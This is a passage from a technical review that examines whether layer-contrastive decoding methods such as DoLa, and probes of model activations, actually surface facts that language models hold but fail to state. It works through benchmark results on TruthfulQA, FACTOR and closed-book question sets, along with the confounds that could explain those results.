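O'Brien and Lewis ran the cutoff-only control on text, using Meta's 2023 LLaMA models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The cutoff alone improved accuracy when they sampled one solution per problem. It did not help when they took a majority vote over several solutions, which already removes much of the sampling noise, but the full contrastive method still did. The full method also beat greedy decoding, raising LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 51.0% to 56.8%. On these problems, then, less random sampling does not explain all of the contrastive method's gain.

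That gain did not extend to recall. On TriviaQA, a closed-book test, the same contrast lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 72.2% to 69.9%. Accuracy also fell from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test that O'Brien and Lewis also treat as factual recall. TriviaQA's answer lists were incomplete, so O'Brien and Lewis used a sample of 100 rejected answers from each method to correct the scores, but the estimated gap stayed at about two points. The totals do not show whether the contrast also brought out facts that greedy decoding missed. No one appears to have published a test of closed-book recall that uses the cutoff alone.

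## Do layer-contrastive methods improve on greedy decoding?

DoLa, the best-known layer-contrastive method, has beaten greedy decoding on several benchmarks. Greedy decoding has no randomness, so reduced sampling noise cannot explain these gains. Surfacing suppressed knowledge may explain them, but the largest gains come from TruthfulQA, where refusals, wording and the scoring formula also affect the result. In a test on closed-book questions, DoLa and greedy decoding scored almost the same.

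### How DoLa scores a token

DoLa converts the vectors from earlier layers into next-token probabilities, as the logit lens does. It finds the early layer M whose distribution q_M differs most from the last layer's distribution q_N, and scores each token by the log of the ratio between them:

$$s(v) = \log\frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)}, \qquad M = \arg\max_j \,\mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average R:

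$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{R(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{R(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and grows as they overlap less. DoLa chooses a new M for each token, from a range of layers that Chuang and colleagues selected using validation questions. It can output only tokens that pass the plausibility cutoff.

Chuang and colleagues designed the method around a pattern they saw in LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing until the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" settled around the middle layers.

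In the Olympia example, suppose the last layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.5 and Olympia 0.3, while the early layer gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The ratios are 1 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia, so DoLa answers Olympia where greedy decoding answers Seattle. But any increase between the layers raises the score, whether or not the answer is true. If Tacoma rises from 0.005 to 0.06, its ratio is 12 and DoLa answers Tacoma. The cutoff does not exclude Tacoma, because 0.06 is more than a tenth of Seattle's 0.5.

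### Which baselines used sampling

Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding, with and without DoLa, for the open-ended TruthfulQA questions and for two reasoning tests, StrategyQA and GSM8K. They used sampling (at T = 0.7) only for Vicuna QA, a set of 80 chatbot questions. GPT-4 rated DoLa's answers better on that set, but DoLa's cutoff also makes sampling less random, so the result could come from reduced noise.

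Their other two tests are multiple choice, and the model generates no text. The evaluator feeds each answer option through the model, adds up its token scores and ranks the options by total. No step involves a random draw, so sampling noise cannot affect the ranking.

Except on Vicuna QA, then, DoLa's gains are not removed sampling noise. Whether they are surfaced knowledge depends on what else the method changed.

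### Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA

The table shows two of TruthfulQA's several multiple-choice measures for four LLaMA models from 2023. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which one designated true answer scores higher than all the false ones. MC2 includes further true answers and measures their combined share of the probability. The last column is for a version of DoLa that always uses layer 0 as the early layer.

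| Model | MC1, ordinary | MC1, DoLa | MC2, ordinary | MC2, DoLa | MC2, layer 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 | 32.2 | 40.6 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| 13B | 28.3 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| 33B | 31.7 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| 65B | 30.8 | 31.1 | 46.9 | 64.6 | 63.6 |

With DoLa, MC2 rises by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 rises clearly only in the smallest model. If DoLa were ranking known facts above misconceptions, both measures should improve.

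About half of the 7B model's gain in MC2 comes from leaving out the softmax that normally ends DoLa's formula. Chuang and colleagues omitted it for this test because the results were better without it. With the softmax, MC2 is 52.2 instead of 63.8, while MC1 hardly changes (31.9 instead of 32.2). The softmax shifts every token's score at a given step by the same amount, so it never changes which token greedy decoding picks and matters only when an evaluator compares the total scores of different answers. That part of the gain would therefore make no difference to anything the model wrote.

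The results for layer 0 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that DoLa surfaces suppressed knowledge. Layer 0 is the embedding of the preceding token, before the model has combined it with the rest of the question, so its distribution cannot contain a tempting wrong answer for the contrast to cancel. Yet contrasting with layer 0 alone produces about 90% of DoLa's gain in MC2 at every model size.

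A third measure, MC3, is the share of a question's true answers that score higher than every false one. It rose by 10 to 14 points, so DoLa changed the order of some answers as well as the spread of probability. But the order can also depend on answer length. Ordinary log-probabilities are never above zero, so an extra token can't raise an answer's total score. DoLa's log-ratios can be positive, so extra tokens can raise the total, which may favour longer answers.

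### Truthfulness and refusals

The open-ended questions are a better test because the model has to write its own answer. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned as a judge rated whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Refusals count as truthful, so the column "truthful when answering" excludes them from both the truthful answers and the total. This calculation assumes that the judge rated every refusal as truthful.

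| Model | Decoding | Truthful | Refusals | Truthful when answering | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Greedy | 30.4% | 2.9% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| 7B | DoLa | 42.1% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| 13B | Greedy | 38.8% | 6.7% | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| 13B | DoLa | 48.8% | 2.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |
| 33B | Greedy | 62.5% | 38.1% | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| 33B | DoLa | 56.4% | 8.2% | 52.5% | 49.1% |
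| 65B | Greedy | 50.2% | 19.1% | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| 65B | DoLa | 54.3% | 4.8% | 52.0% | 49.2% |

The 33B model's combined score rises even though its truthfulness falls. Much of that rise may come from a drop of about 30 percentage points in its refusal rate.

The 7B model gives stronger evidence. It rarely refused under greedy decoding and refused even less with DoLa, which should slightly lower its truthfulness score. But truthfulness rose by 11.7 points, or about 96 more truthful answers out of 817, which neither sampling noise nor refusals can explain.

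The corrected figures suggest that the larger models improved too, since the share of answers that were truthful rose by 13 to 14 points at all four sizes. Fewer refusals could explain the 33B model's entire rise only if it answered about 80% of the newly answered questions truthfully, twice its rate on the questions it had answered before.

These answers still don't show that DoLa can identify which facts the model has learned. On TruthfulQA, the most probable answer is often a misconception, so a rule that avoids it may do better without using any information about truth. Suppose the top answer is true on 30% of the questions and the second answer on 40%. A rule that outputs the second answer on a random half of the questions and the top answer on the rest would score 35%. On an ordinary quiz, where the top answer might be right 70% of the time and the second 10%, the same rule would cut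 accuracy from 70% to 40%. A gain on TruthfulQA is therefore more convincing if the method also does well on ordinary factual questions.

### The repetition penalty

Chuang and colleagues ran DoLa with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. They added it because DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

The penalty is unlikely to explain DoLa's results on reasoning, because in separate tests on StrategyQA and GSM8K it helped DoLa but made ordinary greedy decoding worse. With the penalty, DoLa beat greedy decoding by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA. On GSM8K, it gained 1 to 3 points with the three larger models and lost 0.3 with the smallest. The gains on both tests may reflect better reasoning as much as better recall.

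Chuang and colleagues did not report the same check for TruthfulQA, where the repetition penalty could matter more. Asked why chameleons change colours, the 33B model under greedy decoding wrote "Chameleons change colors to blend in with their surroundings". With DoLa it wrote "They do this as a form of communication and for protection". The second answer avoids the question's words, which the penalty would encourage if it covered the prompt. Many misconceptions repeat the question's wording, so the penalty could make them less likely. The prompt also contains the phrase "I have no comment", so the penalty might reduce refusals too. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty on TruthfulQA would show how much of the gain comes from the contrast.

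### FACTOR and the choice of layer

FACTOR provides better evidence for DoLa because its questions don't target misconceptions. Each question has a passage and four possible continuations, only one of which is factually correct. The table shows accuracy on passages from news articles and Wikipedia. The random version uses a randomly chosen early layer.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, random | News, DoLa | Wiki, ordinary | Wiki, random | Wiki, DoLa |
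|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 58.6% | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 13B | 61.1% | 53.8% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 54.8% | 66.2% |
| 33B | 63.8% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| 65B | 63.6% | 62.1% | 66.2% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 72.4% |

DoLa improves every score. For the two smaller models, the 3.6-point gain on Wikipedia passages is over 100 of about 3,000 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain almost disappears in the 65B model. In the three larger models, contrasting with a random layer does worse than not contrasting, so DoLa's benefit depends on which early layer it subtracts.

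The random-layer test does not show that DoLa picks the layer where a fact emerges. A single fixed layer, chosen on validation questions, did slightly better than DoLa in seven of the eight comparisons. Random selection may do harm partly because it keeps switching layers within a sentence, which combines scores on different scales in the same total. A fixed layer avoids this problem without identifying any facts.

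The cutoff may also contribute to the FACTOR gains. It gives a score of −1000 to any token that fails it, so one improbable word can rule out a whole continuation. If false continuations contain more such words, the cutoff would raise accuracy even without the early layer. Chuang and colleagues did not report a run with the cutoff alone.

### Flat early layers in newer models

DoLa can change the ranking of tokens only if the early layer gives some tokens higher probability than others. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that the early layers DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, barely do this. Their distributions had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early distributions were almost uniform.

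If every token has the same early probability 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, DoLa's score becomes

$$s(v) = \log q_N(v) + \log V$$

When the contrasted layer's distribution is flat, DoLa adds the same constant, log V (about 11.8), to every token's score. This doesn't change how the tokens rank, so greedy decoding with DoLa produces the same text as ordinary greedy decoding. But multiple-choice scoring without the softmax sums the token scores, so an answer gains 11.8 for each token it contains. Suppose a false answer has 5 tokens and a log-probability of −10, while a true one has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −20. Ordinary scoring ranks the false answer higher. The added constant raises the totals to about 49 and 98, so the true answer now ranks higher because it is longer.

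This could explain a curious result from Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. They tested DoLa and three variants on ten models, using only multiple-choice questions. The variants use the model's attention, the weights that show which earlier tokens each layer draws on, to choose the early layer. One picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, another picks the layer with the most spread-out attention, and the third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention.

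On Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa raised MC1 from 31.6 to 35.6 and MC2 from 49.1 to 57.4. All three variants scored within 0.1 of DoLa on both measures, although DoLa used the lower half of the layers and one variant used the upper half. This agreement would be surprising if the gain depended on where a fact emerged. Nearly flat layers would produce it, though *PruneCD* measured the instruction-tuned model and Sakai and colleagues used the base model. Scoring each answer by its ordinary log-probability plus a fixed bonus per token would test this explanation directly.

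The attention-guided methods did better on some older models. On LLaMA-7B, choosing the layer with the most concentrated attention gave a higher MC2 than DoLa (62.8 versus 56.5) but a slightly lower MC1 (33.4 versus 34.6). The choice of layer can also change which questions a model gets right. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa scored 31.9 on MC1, and the variant that chooses layers with spread-out attention scored 29.0. DoLa got 111 questions right that the variant missed, and the variant got 87 right that DoLa missed, so they disagreed on almost a quarter of the benchmark. If these methods reliably brought out known facts, their results should not depend so heavily on the choice of layer.

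On one of the newer models, Google's small Gemma-2-2B from 2024, DoLa cut accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 67.7% to 46.5%. The model's MC2 score on TruthfulQA fell from 42.6 to 3.0, while its MC1 score rose from 27.1 to 34.3. Both TruthfulQA results could be correct only if the average question had more than ten false answers, so the 3.0 is probably a numerical error.

### Greedy decoding on models from 2024

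*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares DoLa with greedy decoding on answers generated by five models. It also tests its own method, ActLCD, which decides at each token whether to apply DoLa's contrast or make the ordinary greedy choice. The table shows the change from greedy decoding in percentage points. The first, second and fifth columns are for TruthfulQA, which GPT-4o-mini graded.

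| Model | DoLa: truthful | DoLa: informative | DoLa: StrategyQA | DoLa: GSM8K | ActLCD: truthful | ActLCD: StrategyQA | ActLCD: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.8 | +20.6 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +10.7 | +7.5 | +7.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | −5.0 | −5.5 | −2.2 | −3.1 | +4.7 | +3.0 | +3.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | +7.8 | +13.3 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +13.5 | +0.4 | +5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +7.3 | +16.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 | +10.5 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
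| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.9 | +3.1 | +1.0 | −4.2 | +7.5 | +6.9 | +0.5 |

DoLa makes most models more truthful on TruthfulQA, but it makes GLM-4 less truthful and less informative. It does worse than greedy decoding with three of the five models on StrategyQA and with four of them on GSM8K. When Zhang and colleagues tested long factual answers on 120 prompts, DoLa changed the share of correct claims by less than one percentage point in every model.

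Informativeness rose by more than truthfulness in all four models that improved. Zhang and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get a combined score. DoLa raised this score from 28.0 to 40.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, and about two thirds of that gain would have occurred even if truthfulness had not changed.

ActLCD beats greedy decoding on all three tests with every model, but it needs training. GPT-4o marked false passages in the models' answers by comparing them with reference answers, and a small network then learned when to apply the contrast. Every word still comes from the language model, so the gains suggest that applying the contrast selectively often leads to a better answer than greedy decoding alone. But because the network learned when to apply it partly from labels based on the correct answers, the gains do not show that the contrast can distinguish true answers from false ones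 by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tried turning on the contrast when the model was confident. For four of the five models, this did worse than greedy decoding on StrategyQA at every threshold. A confident model's top token is usually right, so the contrast has little to correct and may demote a correct token.

In one StrategyQA example, DoLa produced a relevant fact without improving the score. The question is whether the comedian Josh Blue can take part in the Paralympic Games. Greedy decoding described him only as a comedian and answered no. DoLa added that he has cerebral palsy, but then stated that he doesn't compete in sports and also answered no. The model evidently encoded his condition even though greedy decoding left it out. Greedy decoding might also have mentioned it in response to a direct question about his health.

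### Closed-book questions

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant comparison for factual recall. It tests greedy decoding, DoLa and a new method, also called LayerCake, which contrasts the model with a damaged run of itself instead of an early layer. In one damaged run, the first five layers largely ignore punctuation. In another, layers 5 to 16 ignore the words that carry the question's meaning. The method favours tokens that lose probability under this damage. In one example, the intact model names baseball as Japan's most popular sport, and the damaged one names sumo.

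The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, answered correctly. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts.

| Test | Greedy | DoLa | LayerCake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| Natural Questions | 18.2% | 18.1% | 21.6% |
| HotpotQA | 13.7% | 13.7% | 18.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 40.4% | 39.2% | 50.0% |

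DoLa's scores on the first three tests are within 0.03 points of greedy decoding. This suggests that DoLa changed few answers, since corrections and new errors are unlikely to cancel out so closely on all three tests. If it regularly brought out suppressed facts, its scores should be higher than greedy decoding's. Wu and colleagues also report that DoLa's accuracy on FACTOR's expert questions was 11 to 23 points below ordinary scoring on three Llama models. This contradicts the gains on the news and Wikipedia questions, so their settings may be partly responsible, and the same problem could affect their other results for DoLa.

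LayerCake's ten-point gain on TriviaQA is the strongest evidence here that a contrastive method can surface suppressed knowledge, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Wu and colleagues report both exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. By the usual definitions, F1 cannot be lower than exact match, yet it is lower for all three methods on TriviaQA. If their exact-match measure accepts a correct answer anywhere in the output, it may reward longer lists of answers. On F1, LayerCake's gain is 5.4 points.

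Some of the gain may also come from following the question more closely. The damaged run cannot use the question's key words properly, so subtracting its output strengthens their influence on the answer. When the model was asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, greedy decoding and DoLa gave the same list, which began with Henry VIII and ended with James I, a Stuart. LayerCake began with Henry VII and named all five correctly. Here the correct name did overtake the wrong one at the start of the list, and changing that one token was enough to correct the rest.

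## Do models hold facts that neither greedy decoding nor sampling brings out?

Models probably do hold facts that neither greedy decoding nor sampling brings out, although it is hard to say how many. Testing a new decoding method misses any facts that the method also fails to bring out, so researchers have looked for them more directly. Some read a model's internal activations to see which answer they indicate. Others give the model more context, or let it reason first, and check whether it then produces a fact it had failed to state. Both approaches find more knowledge than the models' ordinary answers show, but some of it may only reflect what sounds plausible or what the model can infer from the context.

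### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They collect correct and wrong candidate answers to a question, score every candidate, and count how often a correct one outscores a wrong one:

$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}[S(c) > S(w)]$$

C is the set of correct candidates, W the set of wrong ones, and S the scoring method. The bracket equals 1 when the correct candidate scores higher than the wrong one and 0 otherwise. K = 1 means every correct candidate outscores every wrong one.

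The value of K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of the whole answer, with a variant that adjusts for length. Another, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when prompted to judge whether a candidate answer is correct. The internal method is a probe trained on the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average K than every external method.

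The three models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The candidates were the greedy answer, 1,000 samples at T = 1 and the reference answer, which was added manually for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. The probe beat the best external method for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

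P(True) was always the best external method. The models could therefore identify as correct some answers they were unlikely to generate, and showing this did not require access to their activations.

The question about who makes the Volvo B58 bus shows how the methods differ. The table gives Gemma's scores for six candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
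| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

P(True) raises "Volvo Buses" from last place to a tie for first with "BMW Group", and only the probe ranks both correct answers highest. But a rule that favoured any candidate sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly, so this example alone can't show that the probe found a fact about buses.

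### What each gain in accuracy comes from

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each way of choosing an answer gives a correct one.

| Choice of answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw at T = 1 | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
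| Probe's choice among the samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, correct answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |

Moving from a random draw to greedy decoding adds 7.9 points, which is the net gain from removing sampling noise. Choosing the most probable sampled answer adds another 1.1 points, which come from better search.

Using the probe to choose among the samples adds 1.4 points. This gain comes from picking correct answers over wrong ones to which the model assigns higher probability, as the suppressed-knowledge explanation requires. About three quarters of the 10.4-point gap between a random draw and the probe's choice therefore comes from removing noise, and about an eighth comes from reordering the answers.

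Even the 1.4 points may not all come from suppressed knowledge. Llama and Mistral were prompted to output "None" if they could not answer, so a probe that picks a name over "None" will sometimes be correct. Gemma's prompt lacked this instruction, and Gemma gained only 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 for Llama and 2.0 for Mistral. The table also omits P(True), which might have achieved some of the same gain without a probe.

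Gemma has the largest gap in K but the smallest gain in accuracy. This can happen because K counts every pair, so a probe that moves a correct answer from fiftieth place to tenth raises K without changing which answer comes first.

### Recognising an answer the model never gave

When researchers add the correct answer to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rises by 8.3 points. This gain comes from answers that did not appear in 1,000 samples, so it measures what the model might recognise when given the answer. No decoding method has achieved the same gain, which would require the model to produce those answers itself.

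For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong candidate in roughly one in six of these cases, or about 9% of all questions. That is far more often than chance would produce. Gekhman and colleagues' counts for the questions about spouses imply about 200 different candidates per question, so a random ranking would put the correct answer first about 0.5% of the time.

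The probe must therefore have some information about the added answers, but that information might concern their form rather than their correctness. Its correct training examples were greedy answers that exactly matched the reference answer, while the wrong ones were samples drawn at T = 2. It may have learned to give higher scores to names written as they are in the reference database, which would raise the added answer's score. Adding a wrong answer from the same database, such as the correct answer to another question, would test for this.

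Gekhman and colleagues also tried only one wording of each question, although their definition of knowledge covers all paraphrases of a question. A different prompt might have produced some of the answers that never appeared.

### What a probe might detect

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without identifying the answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a probe did this better than chance on trivia questions, using activations from before the model began to answer. Such a probe may detect only how uncertain the model is.

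Gekhman and colleagues reply that their measure compares candidate answers to the same question. A general sign of uncertainty lowers the scores of all the candidates, so it can't rank the correct one first. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so it would learn to tell answers apart instead of detecting which questions were hard.

That choice also means the probe could have learned to recognise probable answers rather than correct ones, because every correct training example was the model's greedy answer. If it had, it should have ranked candidates much as the output probabilities did. But on the Volvo question it put "BMW", by far the most probable answer, fifth out of six.

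Plausibility is harder to rule out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured its effect on logic problems, where a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. They scored a probe by the chance that it rates a valid conclusion above an invalid one. The score was 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. A negated sentence, for example, often looks wrong by itself. When the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of the things mentioned, the score was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, which suggests that the probe picked up logic as well as plausibility. A similar check on factual questions would score each candidate answer without showing the model the question.

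*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) offers evidence that probes can detect more than plausibility. The method presents a question with several candidate answers and uses the activations to identify which one the model recognises. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it had learned. After unlearning (further training meant to remove particular knowledge), recognition fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. A name should sound as plausible after unlearning as before, so the fall suggests that the probe had been detecting the fact. However, unlearning may have disrupted other signals too, and Dingeto used a different probe from the one in *Inside-Out*.

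*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare facts that a model had seen in training with facts it had not. The models were from the OLMo 2 family, whose training text is public. Without worked examples in the prompt, a linear probe scored 71–83% on facts from the training text and 51–64% on events from after the models' release. If the probe detected only plausibility, it should have done about as well on both. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the main set of unseen questions excluded any that one of the three models had answered correctly even once in 11 attempts. The remaining questions may have been unusually hard to guess.

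Ye and colleagues also report that the models encode rare facts with 84% separability but answer only 54% of the questions about them correctly. The 30-point gap is hard to interpret because guessing would probably score about 50% on the probe's separability measure and less on a multiple-choice test.

### How much is already in the output probabilities

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is present in the output probabilities. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic problems, half of which were invalid. Yet the margin between its logits for "yes" and "no" was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. The model was too inclined to answer "yes", and moving the threshold for that answer raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. With an 8-billion-parameter model,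 the probe scored only slightly higher than the margin, 0.989 compared with 0.980.

This criticism applies less strongly to *Inside-Out*, because the probe ranked answers better than P(True), which is also based on output probabilities. A bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking. Villuri and colleagues also tested artificial logic and maze problems, where the model has to work out the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it.

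These results suggest that some hidden knowledge may be easier to reach than the term implies. If asking a model to check its own candidate answers recovers most of the correct ranking, a decoding method could use those checks, though the candidates would still have to include a correct answer.

### Facts that come out with the right context

Calderon and colleagues avoid probes by testing whether a model can state a fact with and without its original passage. One passage about the Scottish band Love and Money lists three of its founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. If the model supplies his name, they count the fact as encoded. To show recall, the model must also answer questions without the passage, including which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

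The standard for encoding a fact is deliberately looser than the standard for recalling it. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests with the passage, but recalls it only if it answers all four questions correctly without the passage. Calderon and colleagues reason that one success is enough to show that the model stores the fact, whereas usable knowledge should survive a change in a question's wording or direction.

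The table shows results for six of the 13 models. The third column gives a share of all 2,150 facts, excluding the few that could not be graded. The last column gives the share of those unrecalled facts that the model could recall after reasoning.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded but not recalled directly | Recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 25.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 33.7% | 64% |
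| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 35.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 29.9% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 40.2% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 4% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models encode far more facts, but they also leave more of them out of reach.

Recall fails most often where a question differs from what the model probably read in training. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the passage and 74.0% when the question reversed it. For most models, reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so, as with P(True), the models could recognise answers they did not generate.

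Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge found by probes may consist of facts that a model can state in the right context. Changing the wording alone is unlikely to bring out these facts, since they found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. The surrounding passage and the direction of the question mattered more.

### How sampling noise could affect the recall test

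A model passes a question if a majority of its eight responses are correct, so an occasional wrong sample has little effect. If each response has a 90% chance of being correct, the model passes a question 99.5% of the time and all four questions 98% of the time. Noise can cause many failures only when the model is much less certain.

The unequal standards matter for those less certain answers. Suppose a model has the same chance of answering correctly in every test, with or without the passage. If all eight responses can be graded and the draws are independent, the chances of passing are as follows.

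| Chance of a correct response | One question | Encoded (either of two tests) | Recalled (all four questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 59% | 2% |
| 60% | 59% | 84% | 12% |
| 70% | 81% | 96% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 90% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 98% |

At 70%, the model almost always counts as encoding the fact, but more than half the time it fails to recall it. Choosing the most probable answer would pass every test, because that answer is always the correct one. Some of the measured recall failures could therefore be sampling noise.

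Calderon and colleagues checked that eight responses were enough to estimate the share of questions passed to within about half a percentage point. The result is therefore stable, but it could still contain a bias that affects every repetition in the same way. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors under stricter pass thresholds, but noise would also produce this increase.

Still, noise is unlikely to be the main cause. It could explain most of the failures only if a quarter to a third of the facts fell in this narrow range of uncertainty, with the correct answer still ranked first. The small effect of temperature on other recent models makes that less likely. Noise alone also wouldn't make reversed questions harder than direct ones. The model would have to be less certain of the reversed answers, which is itself a problem with recall.

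### Recall or inference from the passage

A model might use the passage to work out an answer it has never stored. Passages average 116 words, and that much context can narrow the possibilities considerably. Someone who reads that a band formed in Glasgow in 1985 has a better chance of guessing its bassist than someone who sees only the band's name.

Calderon and colleagues tried to limit such guessing by choosing details that were hard to guess, making sure the answer did not appear earlier in the passage, and turning reasoning off for these tests. Gemma 3 1B completed only 14.3% of the facts when given the same passages as the other models, which suggests that the passages seldom gave the answer away. Larger models can make better use of clues, so they may still have inferred some answers from subtler ones. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would directly estimate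 how often it can guess correctly.

Even if every encoded fact is truly stored, we can infer little from these results about what a new decoding rule could recover. The passage changes the model's input and therefore the probabilities of all possible answers. A decoding rule can use only the probabilities the model assigns after the question alone, and the correct answer may rank low among them.

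### How reasoning helps recall

In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model recall stored facts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unencoded facts, which the model could not produce even with the passage, were probably harder to begin with.

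Some of the recovery could also come from reduced noise. If reasoning raises the chance of a correct response from 70% to 90%, a fact will often move from failed to successful recall even though the correct answer was already the most probable one. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made these models answer correctly more consistently across the eight responses. That counts against the idea that reasoning merely produces more varied guesses, but it is what we would expect from reduced noise.

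In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide a test that is less sensitive to noise. They drew up to 100 answers to each question from Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off, and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. An answer with a 5% chance on each draw has a 99.4% chance of appearing in 100 draws, so sampling noise is very unlikely to keep it from appearing. Reasoning still raised this share, nearly doubling it in some cases. It must therefore have brought out answers that were very improbable without it. Some may have been lucky guesses, since reasoning can also lead a model to consider more candidates.

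They also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the kinds of questions used in *Inside-Out*. The repeated sentence contains no clue to the answer, and writing it only once helped less, so the extra computation accounts for at least part of the gain. Very long repetitions made the results worse, and no length worked as well as real reasoning.

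Most of the remaining gain seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues extracted these facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement in finding at least one correct answer. The recalled facts played a similar role to the context that Calderon and colleagues took from Wikipedia, except that the model generated them itself.

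Related facts could also let the model deduce the answer instead of recalling it. If deduction were the main reason for the gains, questions that need several steps should benefit most. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found no sign of this, but only about a tenth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions involved more than one step, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

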